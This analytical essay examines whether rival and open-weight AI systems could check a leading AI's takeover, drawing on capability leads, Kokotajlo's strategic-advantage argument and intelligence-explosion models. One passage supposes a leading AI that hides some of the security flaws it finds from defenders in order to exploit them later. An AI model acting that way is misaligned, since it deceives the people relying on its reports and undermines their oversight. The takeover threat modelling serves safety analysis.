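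Successive models can still differ a lot. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. It is a matter of judgement whether a model that can handle tasks more than twice as long is only "slightly" more capable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The strongest models have reached that limit, so the horizon cannot show whether progress has remained smooth since then.

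Results on ARC-AGI-3 look much less smooth. This test, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, places an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of the environments. The best AI score at release was about 0.5% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). At its recent rate, Epoch's index would have risen by only seven or eight points in those six months.

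The percentages may exaggerate the jump in underlying ability. If a model needs several skills at once to make progress in these environments, its score will stay near zero until the last of them is good enough, then rise quickly, even if its ability improves steadily throughout. This is a reasonable defence of continuity in capability, but it is much less reassuring about takeover, where a long series of small improvements might also have no effect until a plan suddenly works.

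Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the information it works with. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came from the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The difference came from the harness, not from progress over time, and it shows that changing the surrounding software can greatly improve what an existing model can do, much as the commenter imagined with long-term memory.

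An averaged index can hide such changes. In the hypothetical ten-step plan, an AI that scored 95% on nine skills and zero on the tenth would average 85.5%. Learning the tenth skill would raise the average to 95%, a gain of about a ninth, but would raise the AI's chance of completing the plan from zero to 60%. Epoch's method is more elaborate than a simple average, but any single score can have this problem. An index could also rise because of gains in mathematics and programming while the AI still lacked a skill that a takeover required. To anticipate a jump, defenders would need to measure the required skills separately and identify which were still missing.

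## How far ahead the leading AI system is in practice

The second premise of the crowded-world argument is that the leading system is never far ahead of the next-best ones. Whether that is true depends on which systems are being compared. One company can lead the next. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer, can lead open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can also have an internal lead, meaning that it has an unreleased model ahead of everything the public can use.

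### The lead over the next developer

Epoch AI has recorded which released model scored highest on its Capabilities Index at each point since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models had taken the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They kept it for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 kept it the longest, for 98 days.

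Companies often replaced their own leading models, so the race between them may have been less close than the frequent changes in the lead suggest. In a later Epoch AI table, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company. OpenAI led for seven months, from April to November 2025, and replaced its own leading model three times in that period.

A system's lead time depends on when another company reaches the same score, so seven weeks is not the lead time. Based on the scores in the later table, the median lead time was about three months. The shortest was two or three weeks, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest was seven months, for OpenAI's o3.

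These figures are sensitive to small differences, because Epoch AI treats any increase in score as a change of leader. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If that counts as a match, o3's lead drops from seven months to under three. For June 2026, one of Epoch AI's two tables puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the other puts it slightly below.

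### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models matter to the crowded-world argument because a hospital or a small country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever its developer later decides.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. They counted the leading model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the test results.

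That test is lenient. When the researchers instead required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The stricter figure seems closer to the real lag, because the average gap in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

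CAISI (2026), a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In a separate evaluation that included two tests with unpublished questions, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the leading American models.

Another index gives a shorter lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, a level that open developers could take much longer to reach. All these estimates measure how long open models took to match earlier models, so a sudden advance by the leader does not affect them until open models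 have caught up with it or clearly failed to.

### The lag in hacking ability

Hacking is one of the skills an AI would be most likely to need in a takeover. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in this skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

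The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and it did so at every level of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded novices to tasks for experts.

The higher figure comes from longer exercises in simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", requires 32 consecutive steps to take over a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A takeover would require both, so the longer exercises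 seem more relevant despite their small number.

AISI warns against applying its estimate to other abilities. Its tests cover only hacking, and the difference between the two figures shows that the lag can vary even within one field. A developer could concentrate its training on programming and security and neglect persuasion or long-term planning. A small lag in hacking would then be poor evidence that open models could help with defence in those areas.

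The estimate also does not show how quickly open models will match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. A summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on cyber tasks in October. Epoch AI uses different tests from AISI, so this does not establish that the gap widened again, but there is little sign that it kept narrowing.

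### The internal lead

A company can use its best model before releasing it, but Epoch AI's record of leading models counts a model only from its release. Epoch lists o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months later. If OpenAI's December version was about as good as the released one, o3 was already the leading model while Epoch's record still listed o1 as the leader.

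There is little public evidence on how long companies use models internally. An announcement or an outside test shows that a model existed by a certain date, but it may have existed earlier. Two cases from 2026 give minimum figures.

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. Its timeline, and that of its successor, ran as follows:

- In March, METR evaluated an early version.
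- On 7 April, Anthropic gave a much stronger version to its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.
- On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was close to the early version of Mythos Preview at hacking but clearly behind the April one.
- On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better than the April version.
- Within days, Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government directive that blocked foreign nationals from using it.
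- On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

The public therefore waited less than two months for a rough equal of the early version. It waited at least nine weeks for a rough equal of the April version, and considerably longer if we exclude a model that was withdrawn within days. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (range three to thirteen), compared with about three months for GPT-5.5 (range one to five). These ranges are wide, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than four months.

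OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back some of its abilities. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only selected customers could use it at first, and that other approved customers were to get access over the following weeks.

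The internal lead was therefore at least 27 days for Astra's general abilities. For its strongest hacking abilities, the lead over even the selected customers was at least nine weeks, and most people still had no access.

Such restrictions became common during 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a June executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though participation is voluntary. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers that month. The later Epoch AI table gives its release date as 9 July, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

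In September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to work on safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

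### Why the internal lead matters most

Defenders can use only the systems they have access to, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't matter to a hospital's security team if both companies keep their best models private. Delays also add up. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another six months to match it, anyone who depends on open models is ten months behind the leader. As an example of what ten months can mean, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 came out that far apart, and Fable 5 scores about 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

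The internal lead is also the hardest for outsiders to measure. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low. Rival companies may have unreleased models nearly as strong as the leader's. In that case the world is crowded in one sense, but only a few companies have these models, and the models help with defence only if those companies use them for it or let others do so.

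### Keeping a model from attackers and defenders

Companies have a good reason to hold these models back. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber because the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. A company can monitor a closed model, ban abusive users and withdraw the model. AISI explains that a company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, since users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Z.ai waited two weeks to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 while it strengthened its safety controls, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026).

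But keeping a model from attackers also keeps it from most defenders, unless somebody steals or copies it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot.

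AI companies can try to get around this problem by giving a model early to people who maintain widely used software or infrastructure, so that they can fix the flaws they can before attackers have anything comparable. Partners in Project Glasswing had early access to Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed over three and a half times as many serious software flaws in June as in any month before the model's release. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for the same reason. If open models took four to seven months to match the April version of Mythos Preview, defenders would have had until some time between August and November to prepare.

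Selective access leaves many defenders out. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that security researchers have complained about the limits on Daybreak Blue, the part of OpenAI's access programme for defenders. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Restricting a closed model protects people most when open models are far behind. As open models catch up, the restriction hinders defenders more and attackers less.

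Selective access also works better against human attackers than against the AI itself. A Glasswing partner that used Mythos Preview to look for flaws was relying on the leading system, or something close to it. A leading system that intended to take over could report most of the flaws it found and keep a few for its own use, and weaker defender systems might not find the ones it left out. Another company's model of similar strength would be more likely to find them. A small gap between developers could therefore help with defence even while their best models remain private, provided that each company lets the other's model examine the same software.

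## How much continuity the argument requires

The crowded-world argument holds only while the leading AI's capability advantage over its rivals is smaller than a unilateral takeover would require. When capabilities grow faster, the leading AI can reach that threshold with a shorter lead in time.

Suppose capability doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind. The follower is then *L*/*D* doublings behind, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). If *M* is the required margin, the argument holds while

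2^(*L*/*D*) < *M*, or *L* < *D* × log₂ *M*.

If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If progress becomes ten times faster, capability doubles about every twelve days, and a four-month lead is ten doublings, a factor of 1,024. If the lead also shrinks tenfold, the factor is still 2. If it shrinks only to one month, the factor is about 5.7. Most of the disagreement is about whether leads shrink as fast as progress speeds up.

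The length of tasks that AIs can do has recently doubled roughly every four months, but task length is only a rough proxy for capability. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave an early estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work people can delegate, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human labour to fix.

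A model with twice the horizon of another can have only a modestly higher success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the S-shaped curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of a task. Suppose each model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. On a task that the follower completes half the time, a leader with twice the horizon would succeed about 64% of the time. On a task a tenth as long, the follower would succeed 88% of the time and the leader 93%.

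*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference between measures mathematically. It compares developers whose spending on computing grows exponentially with those whose spending stays fixed, assuming that both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of a test answered correctly, the gap between the two groups eventually shrinks to nothing, though it may widen first. On a measure without a limit, such as task length, the gap can persist or keep growing. Chess programs on cheap phones can now beat world champions, so the best programs' lead no longer matters to anyone who only wants to beat a human.

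A small lead still matters to someone playing against the best program. Suppose a defender system finds 99% of the 1,000 flaws in some software and the leader finds 99.9%. Their percentages are nearly equal, but the leader has found at least nine flaws that the defender missed.

### A thirty-year lead, speeded up

Kokotajlo (2019) gave the best-known argument that a gradual takeoff could still produce a large enough gap, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

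Kokotajlo started from military history, comparing countries' strength with the Elo ratings used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also than the entire world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In his account, nobody conquered the world because several great powers advanced together and kept one another in check.

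If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead is between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo thought a company could get that far ahead because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. A company also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit, and its parent company covered its losses of about a billion dollars a year.

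He also answered the objection that one project cannot out-invent the rest of the world. In his model, each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and it can use its own secrets as well as everything public. The project with the most secrets can therefore use the most discoveries, even if the others together make far more. A coalition could pool its secrets, but he thought one would be hard to form, and a successful coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

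His arithmetic somewhat overstates the lead. He imagined a one-year lead narrowing to six months midway through takeoff, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If takeoff is 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and the lower half of that range is less than the thirty years he started from.

Later wars give the military premise some support. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

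A reader of Kokotajlo's essay offered Afghanistan as a counterexample. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the invasion ended in political defeat. The same reader doubted that Germany's 1939 army would have got far in 1910, because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have reorganized its economy within a year or two, but acknowledged that he was not a historian. These cases suggest that a thirty-year lead in technology often wins battles but less reliably lets the winner rule the country afterwards, which a takeover would require.

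Another reader noted that the thirty-year figure came from countries that were already large. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year commands about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would need a much longer lead than the United States. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had an even smaller share of the region's wealth when he landed in Mexico, and ruled Mexico three years later. His example is a fair warning against treating income as power, but Cortés had many local allies, which makes his conquest a doubtful model for a unilateral takeover.

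### Two kinds of lead

Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If one project has 100 secret ideas and another has 10, the first is 90 ideas ahead, and its lead in clock time is however long the second will take to reach 100. When everyone starts finding ideas ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

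He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still reaches each point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if the projects kept all their ideas secret, the leader would pull further ahead in ideas, but its lead in clock time would stay the same.

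Real projects also use published research, which Kokotajlo compared to a strong wind blowing on both cars. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, most of its acceleration comes from research that helps its rival equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the wind lets the second car cover it in much less time.

Suppose, for example, that the leader is 30 ideas ahead and its rival gains 10 ideas a month, so the lead is three months. Research then speeds up. Both now get 90 public ideas a month, while the leader finds another 10 in secret and the rival finds 9. After ten months the leader is 40 ideas ahead, but the rival is gaining 99 ideas a month, so the lead is about twelve days.

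The capability gap changes less than the lead in time. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that a model based on that lead might be better than his. If every 30 ideas double capability, the leader in the example goes from 2 times as capable as its rival to about 2.5 times. Without shared progress, the lead would have stayed at three months while capability doubled ten times as fast, and the gap would have grown to several hundredfold or more. Kokotajlo's correction therefore protects the crowded-world argument only as long as most progress is available to everyone.

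He still thinks that a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years in such a takeoff would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology now. He gave up only the claim that a leader could easily keep such a lead. He wrote that if the leader contributes only a small share of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

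The leader's share might not be small. Kokotajlo thinks that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the company keeps its own results secret, everyone else shares theirs, and each discovery adds equally to the number of doublings. The rest of the world then achieves seven doublings for every ten the company achieves, which widens the gap by a factor of 8 after the company's first ten doublings and 64 after twenty. For a company doing 10% of the research, the gap would widen by a factor of 2 after ten doublings and 4 after twenty. These figures assume that nothing leaks and that nobody rediscovers the company's secrets, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

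### Companies, countries and copying

Christiano had objected to the original essay mainly as a claim about companies, because he expected a company that kept its technology to itself to fall behind those that sold theirs. Kokotajlo had thought investors could support such a company for several years. During the discussion, he came to see that in such a fast-growing economy, investors who were rich one year could be poor compared with the next year's investors.

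Christiano conceded much more about countries. In a comment that *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes, he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less and less time as progress accelerated. Unlike a company, a government can tax firms that sell their AI and spend the money on a secret project, so the project's budget grows with the industry.

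Kokotajlo was surprised by the concession and thought the two of them might have misunderstood each other. He was imagining a company, usually one its own AI already controlled, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some deception, not going to war with the United States. If he is right that small groups can capture large ones in this way, a gap between countries could matter even to an AI that starts out inside one company.

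In 2025 he returned to copying in a discussion with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. Davidson's Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that the leading country in AI could probably come to dominate the world economy, but only with a large and coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are abroad, so foreign factories would end up building many of the new machines.

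In the forum thread on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo replied that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If one country's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, he argued, foreign engineers would still need months or years to understand its products, which would be obsolete by then. Spying might even become harder, since no human would need to know the secrets and a country could guard its AIs more easily than a whole industry of people. Davidson asked why AI would speed up designing new products more than copying them, since copiers start with extra clues.

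Davidson assumed the copiers had AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo assumed they had much worse AI or none. Kokotajlo agreed that if other countries had similar AI, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

Whether a lead shrinks depends partly on how large it already is, because followers with better AI can copy the leader faster. A small gap can therefore stay small for years, but a single large jump by the leader, or a few months of strict secrecy, could leave followers copying too slowly to keep up, so that the gap keeps growing.

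The two men also estimated how much difference six months would make in a very fast takeoff like the one in the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped write. Davidson put it at a factor of about a million in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He thought this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. Kokotajlo instead compared how much the AIs sped up research, and estimated about a hundredfold difference. These are rough guesses, but they show how much the size of a gap depends on the unit, so a required margin means little unless its unit is specified.

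### How weaker systems add up

The margin also depends on how well the defender systems combine, which varies with the kind of work.

In some kinds of work, many weaker systems can outdo a stronger one by combining their labour. If the leader does ten times as much work per chip as a defender, eleven defenders that each have as many chips as the leader can together do more work. This is plausibly true of guarding buildings, manufacturing drones and checking a long list of transactions. Davidson's economic argument adds up output in a similar way. If every country could grow equally fast with AI, a country with less than half of world output could not outgrow the others combined, as long as they traded freely.

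A board game experiment gives some support to this way of adding. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AI models to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Over much of the range, a model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed that the same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. In such a contest, twenty small players that pooled their draws would do as well as one player with twenty times the compute of each.

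Jones cautioned that the match might be a coincidence. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that playing strength rose much more slowly with compute in the games they studied than it had in Hex. If strength grew only with the square root of compute, twenty players pooling their compute would be about 4.5 times as strong as one.

For other tasks, such as finding a well-hidden flaw, only the best defender matters. However many defenders there are, the leader then needs only to be far enough ahead of its nearest rival to do something that rival cannot detect or repair. Fogelson and colleagues make the related point that in winner-take-all contests, a competitor that is very slightly ahead can keep winning even if all the competitors are converging on the same level of performance.

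A rating gap, as in Kokotajlo's comparison of countries, treats all the defenders as one player and gives the probability that the leader beats it. Fogelson and colleagues explain that Elo is a logarithmic version of a strength score that works like a number of lottery tickets. A player with nine tickets against an opponent's one wins 90% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extended Elo to single-player tasks by counting the higher score as a win, and modelled the best rating as rising by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Where such a relation holds, the same ratio of compute improves the odds of winning by the same factor.

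Jones points out that Elo ratings rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, where ratings can't predict who will win. Likewise, an AI that is excellent at hacking could have a high average rating and still lose to a weaker system that controls the power supply.

To see how far apart the required margins can be, suppose the leader faces twenty equally capable defender systems, each running on as many chips as the leader. If only the best defender counts, assume the leader can get past it by being 1.5 times as capable. For the rating gap, assume that the leader needs a 90% chance of winning, that capability counts directly as strength, and that the defenders' strengths either add up fully or not at all.

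| How the defenders combine | Required margin | Lead time needed if capability doubles every 4 months | Lead time needed if progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best one counts | 1.5 | 2.3 months | 7 days |
| Rating gap, strengths do not add | 9 | 13 months | 39 days |
| Labour adds up | 20 | 17 months | 53 days |
| Rating gap, strengths add fully | 180 | 30 months | 3 months |

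At a factor of 20, the leader only matches the combined labour of the defenders, so it needs a factor of 180 for a 90% chance of beating them. The required factor also depends on the leader's share of computing power. If the leader had a fifth of the total, with the defenders sharing the rest, it would match their combined labour at a factor of 4, which it would reach with a lead of eight months.

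A lead of about three months, typical of recent leads between companies, corresponds to a factor of 1.7. That exceeds the margin assumed for the case where only the best defender counts, but is far below the margins assumed for the other cases. A takeover would probably involve several kinds of work, so the leader might be well above the margin in one and far below it in another. Attack and defence may also improve at different rates, as Fogelson and colleagues note, because a model can get better at finding weaknesses without improving as much at repairing them.

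These margins also determine how large a jump in capability the argument allows. If the usual gap is a factor of 2 and the required margin is 20, the leader could suddenly become almost ten times as capable and still be unable to defeat the rest. If the margin is 1.5, the leader is too far ahead even when progress is perfectly smooth. Followers also need time to catch up after a jump. If their capability doubles every four months, they would need about thirteen months to match a tenfold advance, unless they could copy it sooner. Any further jump during those months would start from a gap already close to the margin.

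## Whether AI can speed up its own software research without more computers

AI developers have made much of their progress by buying more chips, but chip production and electricity supply limit how many they can use. A software-driven speedup would avoid this limit because AI would improve its own algorithms on a fixed stock of computers. A leader that achieved this might widen its capability lead.

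The feedback loop starts when AI systems doing AI research find better algorithms. These let the same chips run more copies of the AI, or a more capable version of it. The developer then has more research labour, so it finds the next improvements sooner. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson says the top researchers behind today's biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits", whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that equalled them.

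*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Running more copies of an AI speeds up only the tasks it can already do, while a more capable AI also leaves fewer tasks for people. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks, one of which they spend choosing the experiments. If AI does everything else instantly but cannot choose the experiments, the project still takes a week, however many copies the company runs.

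### How fast the loop would run

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply an older economic model of innovation to AI. Let *S* be the level of software. If *S* doubles, an AI of a given ability takes half as much computing to train. Let *R* be research effort. In the model,

growth rate of *S* ∝ *R*^λ × *S*^(−β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ describes how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort.

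Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If each doubling of *S* also doubles the AI labour that those chips supply, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^k, where *k* = λ − β.

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, which makes *k* positive, and slows down if *r* is below 1, which makes *k* negative. The following table assumes λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes four months.

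| *r* | *k* | Months taken by each of the first four doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | Acceleration |
| 1 | 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | Slowdown |

Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely good software in less than fourteen months. Real software would run into limits first. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that a program already using 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at until the remaining parts limit progress. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to the limits of software. Its other main inputs are the initial boost from automating research, how much effort is lost when many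 researchers work in parallel, and *r*.

Each cycle of the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this delay is pivotal, and that reaching infinite growth in finite time is harder than recent economic models suggest. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, however clever its designers are, and successive generations improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Software would improve 1,024-fold in a year, and the improvements would keep getting bigger, but *S* would be finite on every date.

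### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has observed this loop running without people, so researchers estimate *r* from the history of human research, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. They combine it with estimates that research staff and the chips available for experiments each roughly triple every year. On these figures, software efficiency doubles about once for each doubling of research effort, so *r* is about 1, which is the boundary.

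Other published figures would put *r* well above or below 1. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that software efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples every year, that implies an *r* of about 2.1. Another study looked only at pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. It found yearly improvements of 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which would give an *r* of about 0.8 and 0.4, respectively.

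Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. If those AIs now do a large part of the work, effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, so the same rate of software progress implies a lower *r*.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think acceleration is more likely. They argue from historical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means *r* could be above 1.

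*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several reasons to distrust all such estimates. The estimates measure how efficiently developers train AI, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for other measures of software quality. They also depend on which researchers one counts. If neighbouring fields contributed ideas but grew more slowly than AI research, including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of *r*. Finally, economists have checked these models only against economies growing by a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

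A more serious problem is that the data come from years when computing grew very rapidly. Some algorithms, such as the transformer behind today's language models, improve on older designs much more when developers train them with a lot of computing than with a little. An estimate of *r* might therefore overstate how much progress software would have made on a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. With a fixed supply of chips, capability would eventually stop rising, however good the algorithms became. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation of the same data. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they knew more chips were coming, and might have found different ones if they had expected the supply to stay fixed.

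### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Progress is compute-bound when the supply of chips limits it more than ideas or research labour do. AI research uses many chips for experiments. By one Epoch AI estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even if a million AI researchers each thought of a promising change to a training method, they might still have to wait for chips to test it.

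Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. The higher σ is, the more easily extra labour makes up for missing chips. Suppose labour and chips are equally important at first, and research labour then rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed.

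| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

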